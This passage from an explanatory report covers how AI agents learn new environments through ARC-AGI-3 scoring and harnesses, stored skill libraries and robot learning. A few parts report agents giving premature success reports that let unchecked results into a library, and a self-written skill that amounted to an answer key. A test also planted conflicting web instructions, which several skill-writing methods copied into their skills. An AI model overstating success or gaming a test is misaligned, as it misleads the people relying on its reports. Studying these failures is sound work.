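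The agent cannot use such a map to predict what will happen on screens it has not visited. Suppose pressing a key has moved a red block one cell to the left three times. The map contains three arrows, one for each move. But the rule "this key moves the red block one cell left unless a wall is in the way" covers every position of the block, including those in later levels. If the agent writes the rule as a short program, it can also test a whole route in the program before making any move in the game.

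To find the right rule, the agent needs actions on which its candidate rules disagree. Suppose it has four candidates that seem equally likely. If all four predict the same result for an action, taking that action teaches the agent nothing. If two predict one result and two another, the action eliminates two candidates whatever happens. The expected information, in bits, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible result. An even split gives 1 bit. A split of three to one gives only 0.81 bits, because the agent will usually eliminate just one candidate.

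The agent can also test a rule against what it has already observed. Retrodict, an entry by Ryan Brown on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, logs every frame of the game. The model has to show that a proposed rule reproduces this record before it uses any live actions on that rule. The check takes computing time but no live actions, which is useful when actions are scarce or risky.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into two problems. In "state grounding", the agent decides which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter. In "mechanism discovery", it works out how these change after an action and writes the rules as a program. The paper's harness, Schema, compares the program's predictions with the history of play, uses the program to plan, and revises it as new observations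 come in. Starting with state grounding makes sense, because an agent that has mistaken two touching blocks for one object will struggle to find a simple rule for how they move.

Some models develop their own methods for handling unfamiliar environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra expressed the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves.

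### Tests, notes and scripts

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that learns each game entirely through what it writes down. It works roughly as follows:

1. The agent makes a guess about the game's rules and tests it with a short batch of actions.
2. If the guess holds up, the agent records it in a file as a confirmed rule. If not, it records the guess as ruled out.
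3. It saves scripts it can reuse, so it doesn't have to work out the same procedure twice.
4. When it runs out of context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once), it continues in a new one with the same files.

Short batches limit how many moves the agent wastes on a wrong guess. If it made thirty moves based on a false rule, it could waste most of them and then have trouble telling which move went wrong. Recording rejected guesses stops the agent from testing them again, but it carries the same risk as the island agent's note about jumping, because if a poor test leads the agent to reject a true rule, the error stays in the file.

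Frieder did not train any weights on the test games or give the agent a learned exploration policy, so everything the agent learns about a particular game is in its context and files.

The developers had still prepared the system thoroughly for the competition. They compressed Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-source model with 176 billion parameters, so it could run several agent sessions on limited hardware without internet access. They recorded the agent's runs in a form suitable for further training. One of their selected submissions used weights trained by reinforcement learning, which the system swapped in after six of the nine hours allowed. Their best ARC-AGI-3 submission, which ran on one graphics card, scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits this result to many complementary choices in design, inference and training, so we can't tell from the score how much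 the note-taking contributed.

Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, according to results the Foundation released on 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). An earlier Tufa agent, The Duck, won an interim prize in June, and ARC Prize (2026) describes how it worked. The software turned the game state into Python variables, and a small open-source model with 27 billion parameters wrote and ran code to examine them. The model could view the board as an image or as a grid of characters, or zoom in on a region. After each action, it looked at the result and wrote more code. The software continually dropped the oldest messages to stay within the model's context window.

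Tufa found that the model played worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised. The team attributed its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images. The third-placed entry in June had an elaborate system for proposing and ranking several possible actions, but its best run had that system switched off entirely. These are competitors' reports, not controlled experiments, but they suggest that a capable model often needs little more than a way to run code and see the results.

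### How ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure how well an agent explores an unfamiliar environment, models it, finds a goal and plans. In the Foundation's official tests, the model's prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest of the prompt describes the reply format and states that the whole reply will carry over to the next turn.

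The designers left out anything that could reveal the rules to a player who knows human culture, including letters, numbers, pictures of keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and the later ones combine what the player has learned so far. To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

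The Foundation has made 135 games and published 25 of them as a demonstration. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It reserves the other 55, which are "fully private", for the competition. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones, so an agent that has practised on the public set still has to discover new rules.

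The Foundation also tested people. *ARC-AGI-3* describes 90-minute sessions in San Francisco where members of the public tried games they had never seen. They received no task-specific instructions and had one attempt at each game, although they could restart a level. The testers asked them to stop playing a game after 20 minutes and cut them off after 30. Participants earned $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

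On this basis the Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but individual people do much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts on the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) were full solutions. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only two of fourteen solved bp35. The private games are harder, so the typical success rate on them may be lower still.

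### How the score works

The score measures how few actions an agent needs compared with people who were also playing for the first time. For each level, the Foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the baseline h, or the slower of the middle two if their number is even. If the agent takes a actions, its score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

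An agent that never finishes the level scores 0. Later levels count for more, because level l has weight l. The score for a game with n levels is the weighted average

E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

with the restriction that E can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed. The benchmark score is the average of E over all games.

Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each, and an agent solves three of them in 10, 20 and 40 actions.

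| Level | Actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | Not solved | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | Not solved | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.6875 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 1.6875/15 = 11.25%. The restriction caps the score at 6/15 = 40%, so it makes no difference here. If the agent had solved the same three levels in 10 actions each, it would have scored the full 40%.

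This is the version the Foundation published in April 2026. It had originally compared agents with the second-best human player and capped each level at 100%. ARC Prize gives two reasons for the change. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest number of actions out of reach. And a player who beat the baseline easily on every level but one still ended up below 100%. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. (The new cap is slightly ambiguous. The formula allows a level score of 1.15², or about 132%, while the accompanying text gives 115% as the maximum. This affects only how far a very efficient level can make up for a poor one.)

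In official tests, the Foundation also stops an agent that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. Finishing just within that limit earns about (1/5)² = 4% for the level, so trying actions at random earns almost no score. Only moves in the game count as actions. An agent can reason at length, run code or replay its records without lowering its score, which favours agents that build a world model and test their plans on it before acting.

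### From under 1% to 100%

When the Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semi-private games, with 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. If the games had five levels each, an agent that solved only the first level of every game, as efficiently as people do, would score 1/15, or 6.7%, so these models were failing to get through even the first levels efficiently. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for these two later models.

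Scores then rose quickly. According to Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, about four times the previous record. In September, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features. The December scores in the table come from Faisal.

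| 2026 | Model | Standard test | With the company's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A middling score is hard to interpret without more detail. A score of about 63% could come from an agent that completed every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or from one that played almost as efficiently as people but always failed the last of five levels. A score of 99.9% is clearer, because the agent must finish nearly every level at close to human efficiency or better. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. That comparison leaves out people who never completed the level,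 and people failed more than half of their attempts on the easier public games, so Astra is well ahead of a typical member of the public at these puzzles.

The competition agents' scores of 72.56% and 75.56% shouldn't be ranked with the official test scores. Their developers prepared them for ARC-AGI-3, whereas the official tests are meant for models that nobody has specially prepared. The Foundation also set aside a separate group of games for the competition. Still, the competition agents ran on limited hardware, while a full test of a leading company's model can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

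### What the two harnesses remember

Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% come from the same model run with two different harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, which the Foundation calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. When the conversation grows too long, the adapter compacts it so the model can keep using its earlier work.

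OpenAI had made the case for these features before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game, yet it did badly on simple 2D puzzles. OpenAI blamed two things the official test software did. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plan behind them, and had to work out the game again on every turn. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost its earliest observations.

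OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with retained reasoning and compaction turned on. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it produced a sixth as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). Sol solved all six levels of the game cd82, where no leading model had got past the first level in the official test. Eight of the eleven people who tried the game had solved it.

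Sol's 38.3% is not comparable with Claude Opus 5's score, although it seemed to put Sol ahead. Sol's starting score of 13.3% came from the public games, which are easier than the private ones, and Opus 5 did not have OpenAI's memory features. Similarly, Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise.

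Constantin also reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. At "none", a model should produce little private reasoning for the adapter to keep. Much of the gain may therefore come from the adapter's fuller record of what the model has seen and done, though the Foundation has not published a test that separates the effect of this record from the effect of keeping the reasoning. On the games that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

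Constantin's title goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model. The replay harness that scores 100% on the public games contains the solutions, but the adapter, as the Foundation describes it, contains no strategy for any game and only lets the model keep what it has worked out. The features are also part of a general service that OpenAI sells, so Astra's 99.9% is good evidence that a model can learn these games without help designed for them.

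The standard harness is still useful because it treats every company's model the same way. A model using it has to decide what to write down, and some do this much better than others. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with this harness, 11 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. People can also read the notes, but the Foundation describes the reasoning state that the adapter preserves as "opaque", so an outsider may be unable to check what the agent believed when it made a move.

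Results from either harness don't show how much the companies' training resembled the test. Gemini 3's use of the colour codes had already raised that doubt about the Foundation's earlier puzzles. A company could also generate many games that look like ARC-AGI-3 and train on them. The private games make this less effective because their mechanics differ from the public ones, but nobody can rule out such training from the scores alone.

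### When people supply the strategy

Some harnesses, however, contain advice about how to play. Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three public games, then tested them on the full public set. The results fell at two extremes. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from failure to near-perfect play on one game but did no better on another. The success on the first game showed that the model could read the grid and operate the controls. It had lacked a strategy, and the one the researchers supplied did not work on every game.

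The harness in that example, from Duke University, lets the model run Python code to search the record of what it has seen and done, so old grids don't fill the context window. The idea has lasted better than those early results might suggest. The Duck took a similar approach, and Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, one of the Duke harness's developers, and co-authors won first place in the competition's paper track for a system that lets the model search its complete history with code. Such a tool is useful in any game, unlike a strategy for one kind of puzzle.

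Very high scores on the public games deserve more caution. Zeng and colleagues report 98.98% for Schema with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran each game once, reran it with a stronger model or setting if the score was below 80, and kept the better result, which an agent facing an unfamiliar environment for the first time can't do. Three entries on ARC Prize's community leaderboard also score between 99% and 100% on the public set, at costs from $400 to $2,986. The teams report these scores themselves, and anyone can study the public games in advance. The developer of the third-placed June entry, whose agent was tested on hidden games, found that results on the public games did not reliably predict its place on the leaderboard.

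### What the games leave out

The strongest results come from a grid environment that is unusually easy to experiment in. The grid does not change while the agent thinks, so a model can spend minutes on a single move without lowering its score. A driverless car at an unfamiliar junction has to act while other vehicles are moving, so it cannot take that long to decide.

The games also respond consistently. The designers can replay a recorded series of moves and get the same result, so one clean test is often enough to reject a rule. In a noisy environment, rejecting a rule after one test would be a mistake. Suppose a robot has a method for picking up a cup that works 90% of the time. If the robot rejects any method that fails its first test, it has a 10% chance of discarding this one. With ten such methods, the chance of discarding at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The robot therefore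 has to repeat its tests, which takes more time and gives it more chances to break something.

Mistakes in the games do little lasting damage. Some games have an undo key, and a player who gets stuck can restart the level. The score counts a fatal move the same as a harmless one, so an agent that learns a rule by losing a life and needs 10 further moves will usually score higher than one that learns it safely in 20. The Foundation argues that counting actions also accounts for risk, since an agent that acts less is exposed to fewer hazards. But if the agent controls a furnace or a company's only copy of its data, the one that learns safely could be the better choice despite its lower score.

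Finally, an agent in these games has to work out what winning means, but it doesn't have to judge whether it has won. The level ends when it reaches the goal, which confirms its guess. A robot asked to tidy a room gets no such signal. It may put everything in a cupboard, treat that as success, and do the same in the next room.

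## How an agent stores skills and checks that they work

A robot that has tidied one room needs to store what it did in a form it can reuse when tidying the next. Agents can now store skills quite easily, but they are much less reliable at judging whether those skills work.

### What a stored skill contains

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave reinforcement learning a formal account of skills in 1999. They called a skill an *option*, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their framework as the most widely used one for actions that last more than one step. An option has three parts:

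o = (I, π, β)

I is the set of states in which the agent can start the option, π is the policy it then follows, and β(s) is the probability that the option stops in state s. In an option for opening a door, I might contain every state in which the robot can reach the handle of a closed door. The policy π moves the arm, and β is 0 until the door is open and 1 after that. With these values, a robot at a locked door would pull the handle forever. If β is instead 0.05 while the door is closed, the robot gives up after 20 steps on average.

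*When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) describes how an agent uses options. A higher-level policy picks one that can start in the current state, the option runs until it stops, and the higher-level policy picks again. It values an option that lasts k steps by the rewards collected along the way plus the value V of the state s′ where the option ends:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Options make planning much easier. A task that takes 60 steps, with four actions available at each, has 4⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁶. With four options that last 20 steps each, the agent chooses among 4³ = 64 sequences. But it can find only the plans that its options can produce.

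Language-model agents store skills as text and code. In the usual format, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, a skill is a folder with a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts and reference material. At first the agent sees only each skill's name and a short description, and it loads the rest if the description seems to fit the task. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million such skills in public collections, including duplicates across collections. About 60% of those they could download consisted of a single file.

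Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, define a skill by six parts: an activation condition, instructions, constraints on where it applies, tools, an execution policy and intended effects. The activation condition and constraints correspond roughly to I, and the instructions and execution policy to π. The definition has no direct counterpart to β, but an agent can decide whether it has finished by comparing the intended effects with what happened. Some developers add explicit stopping points. For example, each robot skill in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists when it applies, the inputs it needs and its named exits. The starting conditions are still looser than an option's, because a language model has to judge from a description whether a skill fits.

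### From one success to a library

*Voyager* (2023), which introduced the Minecraft agent of that name, established much of the cycle that later systems use. As *VoyagerVision* (2025) explains, Voyager uses a language model in three roles, to pick the next task, to write a program that carries it out, and to check the result and explain any failure so that it can rewrite the program. Programs that pass go into a library, where later programs can build on them. With the library, Voyager made diamond tools in one run of three. When the researchers removed the library, it made no diamond tools, though it still made iron ones in all three runs. Voyager had a good deal of help, since it controlled its character through ready-made commands and didn't have to learn to see or move.

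Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SimSkill*, applied a similar cycle to professional software. Their agent teaches itself to use SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, as follows:

1. A curriculum agent looks at the stored skills and past failures and proposes a task that would fill a gap.
2. The system searches the descriptions in its library and retrieves at most ten relevant skills and pages of background knowledge.
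3. An action agent writes and runs scripts, with up to five tries at fixing errors.
4. A critic agent examines the result. If it rejects the work, a new action agent tries again with the critic's comments, up to three attempts in all.
5. The system saves a full record of the task. If the record contains something new and reusable, the system updates a similar skill or writes a new one.
6. After every ten changes, it searches the library for duplicates, broken links and outdated instructions.

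SimSkill began with 5 skills and 10 knowledge pages. After running for about 80 hours on Claude Opus 5, it had 150 skills and 153 pages. Combining old skills into a new one also tests the old ones. For example, the agent combined earlier skills, including one for importing maps, into a skill that reconstructs drivers' routes from sparse GPS data. While building it, the agent found that the map-import script failed for areas west of Greenwich, where longitudes are negative. It repaired the script and stored the repair along with the new skill.

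A failed attempt can still produce useful knowledge. The curriculum agent once assumed that SUMO could not simulate a bike-sharing scheme with a limited number of bikes. The action agent tried three times and reported a limit of this sort each time, but the critic showed after each attempt that the simulator could do it. The system stored no skill but wrote a page on what SUMO can do. Without the critic, it might have kept a false belief, like the island agent's note that jumping was useless.

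*OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns office and image-editing programs by working through their menus and buttons. It follows one path as far as it goes, then restarts the program and replays its actions to return to an earlier branch, much as Go-Explore does. It saves the steps for each function it completes and combines them into longer procedures. It also records functions it repeatedly failed to complete. If a user later asks for one of these, the agent stops early and reports an error, which saves time but could make it give up on something it can now do.

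OSExpert completed around 30% of long tasks, compared with at most about 10% for the existing agents tested. Its developers gave it no program-specific practice tasks or demonstrations, but they supplied a database of methods for delicate operations such as tracing an object's outline.

### Outside the model or in its weights

OSExpert keeps its skills in a library and also uses them to train a small language model that plans whole tasks in one go. Training can make a skill faster to use, but it can also erase old abilities, because a model uses the same weights for many skills.

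Training a model on a new task can make it worse at an old one, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its error is (w − 1)² on the old task and (w − 3)² on the new one. After training on the old task, w = 1 and the old error is 0. Training on the new task alone then moves w to 3. The new error falls to 0, but the old error rises to 4, and nothing in the training penalizes that increase. Training on both tasks together would end at w = 2, with an error of 1 on each. A large network has many more weights, so there are often values that suit both tasks, but training only on the new task may not lead to them.

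One remedy is to mix old examples into the new training, which requires keeping them. Another, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, is to add a penalty for changing weights that the old task depends on:

new error + (λ/2) · F · (w − w_old)²

F measures how strongly the old task depends on the weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, if λF = 2, training ends at w = 2, so the model keeps part of the old skill but learns the new one less well. OSExpert avoids this trade-off by leaving the planner's original weights fixed and training a small set of extra weights for each program.

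Most of the other agents in this section store new skills only outside the model. People can read and correct such skills, and other models can use them. Badhe and colleagues add that many routines depend on tools and company conventions that change faster than developers can retrain a model. But an agent with an external library can still lose abilities, because changing one skill can break others that use it, and a skill is useless if the search fails to find it. SimSkill's ordinary file search handled about 300 items, but its developers think a library of tens of thousands may need a better method.

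### When the check is wrong

SimSkill relies on the assumption that checking a result is easier than producing it, which is often true. A critic can rerun a traffic simulation and see at once that the output file is empty, but it is harder to tell whether a simulation that ran properly answers the question.

How far an agent can trust a check also depends on how often it succeeds in the first place. Suppose a share p of its attempts are correct, and the check passes a share t of the correct ones and a share f of the wrong ones. Then the share of stored skills that are correct is

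pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

A check that sometimes passes wrong attempts is less trustworthy in an unfamiliar environment, where the agent fails more often. Suppose the check passes 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, about 97% of what it stores is correct. If it succeeds only 20% of the time, about 69% is correct. Retrying until an attempt passes doesn't help by itself, because at that 20% success rate about 31% of the accepted attempts would still be wrong.

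Errors compound when skills build on one another. If each skill has a 90% chance of being correct and errors are independent, a procedure that uses five skills has only a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of having all five correct. Later use may expose a fault, as it did with the map-import script, but only if the fault causes a visible failure.

Agents sometimes skip the check. While developing SimSkill, Liu and colleagues found that the process often stopped when the action agent reported success, so unchecked results could get into the library. In trials, a weaker model in charge of the process sometimes took a polished report as a sign that the whole job was finished. Liu and colleagues added explicit reminders to the instructions and suggest using an external program to confirm that every step has taken place.

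### Practice tests without the answers

In a simulator, an agent can at least see what happens when it runs its scripts. For many tasks, though, it has only a request and no example of a correct answer. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes its own practice tests for such tasks.

OpenSkill first searches the web for ways to do the task and plans one to four skills. It then searches separately for facts it can use to check results. These may be values that can be worked out by hand for a small input, known properties of a dataset such as its number of rows, published examples with known outputs, or ways to cross-check a result with another tool. The system removes the benchmark's name from every search so that it doesn't find the answers.

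Next, the agent drafts the skills and tries them on the task, and a separate session of the language model writes the tests. This session has access to the files the agent produced but not to the agent's code or reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the agent's assumptions. If a result fails, the agent revises the skill, up to three times. It can also search again if the problem seems to be missing knowledge rather than a programming error. The benchmark's own tests stay hidden until the final evaluation.

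Yan and colleagues compared the two sets of tests on 84 tasks. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Correct by the hidden tests | Wrong by the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed OpenSkill's tests | 33 | 25 |
| Failed OpenSkill's tests | 8 | 18 |

OpenSkill's tests passed 58 of 84 results, but only 33 of those 58 (56.9%) were correct. That is just eight percentage points above the rate for all 84 results, of which 41 (48.8%) were correct. The tests also passed 25 of the 43 wrong results. These figures suggest that the tests are poor at catching wrong results, although Yan and colleagues conclude that they are good enough to control skill creation on their own.

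Twelve of the 25 wrongly passed results were near misses, which passed 81% of the hidden tests on average but needed to pass all of them. Skills behind such results may still be useful. Another 11 were partly right, such as a correctly formatted file with wrong numbers. The other two, a chemical search and a code translation, were entirely wrong because the model didn't know enough about the subject to write meaningful tests. A separate session can't fix that if its model has the same knowledge gap.

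In a sample of 15 tasks, OpenSkill's tests covered 88.9% of the things that the human-written tests checked. This coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests are useful, because a test can check the right quantity and still accept a wrong value.

Revising a skill too many times can also fit it to mistakes in the tests. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.6% on SocialMaze, a set of social-reasoning puzzles. With skills, it scored 82.7% when revision was limited to three rounds, but only 79.9% with a limit of five and 78.0% with a limit of ten. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), which describes another system that tests skills before storing them, also notes that a skill that passes generated tests may still be wrong.

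### Self-written and human-written skills

Li and colleagues measured how much skills help on 87 professional tasks, from software engineering to finance, each with an automatic pass-or-fail test. Skills from human experts raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness. On a flood-risk task, the rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%, because the skill named the standard statistical method and explained how to apply it.

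For three of the combinations, the agents also wrote their own skills. One session studied the task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. A new session then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
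| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points. To find out why, Li and colleagues read a small selection of runs with extreme results. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills, which explains why they didn't help but not why the scores fell. In Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes took up effort that the task needed.

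Other skills stated errors as fact. For a task that involved calculating the mass of a scanned object, the agent wrote that the measurements were in millimetres. In the next session, the agent relied on this and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The human-written skill included a warning against assuming millimetres. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the example is less clear than it first seemed. The most successful self-written skill was essentially an answer key that listed the exact faults in the program the agent had to repair.

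Other comparisons found a smaller loss. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an earlier SkillsBench result in which self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 1.3 points. When Yan and colleagues had agents write skills and use them immediately, the score fell by 1.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6 but rose by 7.2 for GPT-5.2. Agents therefore seem to gain little, on average, from writing down what they already know. The larger losses in the table may come partly from splitting the work between two sessions.

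### What outside information adds

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLALCHEMY*, tested whether web access helps in writing skills. In a pilot study on the SkillsBench tasks, they used the official skill-writing tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, with and without web access, and tried the resulting skills with four combinations of model and harness. Compared with having no skills, agents scored 1.4 points lower on average with skills written without web access and 5.5 points higher with skills written with it. Wang and colleagues say the stronger tool still left agents about 14 points behind those with human-written skills, although the gap in their full results is about 12.

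They say this is because web pages rarely contain ready-made skills. A travel guide might describe a week in Europe with children, but a skill for planning trips has to work for other travellers and places. SkillAlchemy asks paired questions to find what changes between cases, such as how the plan would differ for someone travelling alone. It turns a procedure into a general instruction only if a source says it applies broadly or evidence from different situations supports it. Otherwise it keeps the procedure as an example for one kind of case, or leaves it out if the evidence is weak or conflicting.

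Wang and colleagues ran every method five times on each task with the same four combinations, which gives 1,740 attempts per method.

| Skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.9% |
| Anthropic's tool, with web access | 40.6% |
| OpenAI's tool, with web access | 42.2% |
| OpenSkill | 46.0% |
| MUSE-Autoskill | 47.2% |
| Human-written | 54.4% |
| SkillAlchemy | 55.8% |

SkillAlchemy's lead over human-written skills is within the margin of error, but matching those skills without an expert is a strong result. OpenSkill gained 10.1 points here, compared with 18.1 and 17.1 in Yan and colleagues' tests with two older models. The difference is hard to interpret because the models changed and the tasks may have too. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the current set of 87 tasks shares only 79 with an earlier set of 86, and some of the shared tasks have changed.

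Web access also introduces a source of error. Wang and colleagues added a document with conflicting instructions to the material for four tasks. SkillAlchemy never included the bad instruction in a skill and passed 17 of 20 runs, compared with 18 without the document. The four other automatic methods wrote it into the skill in 9 of 16 cases, and their successful runs fell from 58 of 80 to 35. Four tasks are too few to show how often this would happen in practice, but an agent that learns from the web needs some way to deal with sources that disagree.

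### Why the results differ

SimSkill's library was more useful than the self-written skills in SkillsBench. Liu and colleagues tested the library on two sets of 40 traffic-simulation tasks that the agent had not practised, comparing three models using SimSkill with the same models in plain Claude Code.

| Model | First set, without → with SimSkill | Harder set, without → with SimSkill |
|---|---|---|
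| Qwen3.7-Max | 13 → 23 | 0 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34 → 38 | 19 → 27 |
| GLM-5.2 | one fewer with SimSkill | no change |

Qwen gained the most, solving ten more tasks, an increase of 25 percentage points. Three of the ten came from SimSkill's procedure of attempting, checking and retrying, since Qwen solved 16 tasks with an empty library, three more than without SimSkill. DeepSeek gained nothing from the procedure alone, so its four extra tasks on the first set came from the stored skills and knowledge. Liu and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on how well a model follows long instructions and acts on what it retrieves, which may be why GLM gained nothing.

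SimSkill's agents wrote their skills after doing the work and seeing the simulator's output, whereas the SkillsBench agents wrote theirs without solving the task. The simulator also gave the model new information, as the web did for OpenSkill and SkillAlchemy. *SoK* draws a similar contrast with Voyager, where the game showed whether each program worked. SimSkill also searches its library during every task, so its agents were less likely to overlook a relevant skill.

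Yan and colleagues' results on SocialMaze support this explanation. Without web searches or its own tests, OpenSkill scored 74.5%, seven points below the agent without skills. Adding only searches raised the score to 80.6%, and adding only tests raised it to 80.8%. OpenSkill beat the agent without skills only when it used both, scoring 82.7%. On these puzzles, therefore, much of the benefit of searching and testing came from preventing bad skills from doing harm.

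SimSkill's gains may instead come from a stronger model's notes helping weaker ones, since Claude Opus 5 built the library and the tests used three other models. Liu and colleagues did not report whether Opus 5 does better with its own library. Opus 5 also judged the results, but a second judge, GLM-5.2, assessed two of the models on the harder tasks and gave SimSkill the higher average score for both.

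Most of these studies also give the agent skills chosen or written for the task. In practice, an agent has to choose from whatever its library contains, and *SkillBuffBench* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this. Extra skills can hinder an agent even when people have chosen them. In SkillsBench, scores rose by 18 to 19 points on tasks that came with one to three human-written skills, but by 10 points on tasks with four or more.

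A skill should also work on related tasks, but there is less evidence about this. Wang and colleagues reused skills for converting a 3D scene to another file format, unchanged, on two variants of the task, with five runs of each. An agent with SkillAlchemy's skill succeeded in four of the five runs on each variant. Without a skill, it succeeded in four runs on the first variant and three on the second, one fewer in total. With the human-written skill, it succeeded in all five runs of the original task but only one run of the second variant, two fewer than without a skill.

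## How robots learn new physical tasks

SimSkill's agent could rerun a failed traffic simulation without breaking anything. Practice is harder for a robot. If it spills coffee while learning to use an espresso machine, someone has to wipe the counter and put the cup back before the next attempt. Each attempt may also take several minutes. As with tidying a room, the robot may not know whether it has succeeded. A bad movement can also break the cup, the machine or the robot.

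Robots also have little recorded experience to learn from. Language models train on text that people had already written, but somebody has to run a robot to get robot data, which makes it expensive, as Fu notes in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning* (2026). Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, speaks of a "100,000-year data gap" between robots and chatbots, according to CITRIS's *Robot butlers on the horizon?*

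A robot that has learned to load mugs into a dishwasher may then face a new object (a wine glass), a new room (another family's kitchen) or a new task (folding laundry). It may also have to control a new body, such as an arm with different joints and cameras, which may move differently in response to the same command. A robot can handle one of these changes well and fail at another, so a success rate means little unless we know which of them the robot was tested on.

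### Copying demonstrations

In the first method, people steer robots through many tasks by remote control, and developers train a large neural network to copy them. The network is usually a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, which is a model already trained on images and text that is then trained to produce movements as well. One example is π0.6, from the company Physical Intelligence. It receives pictures from three cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "make me an espresso". It first outputs the next step in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and then produces 50 commands per second for the joints and grippers.

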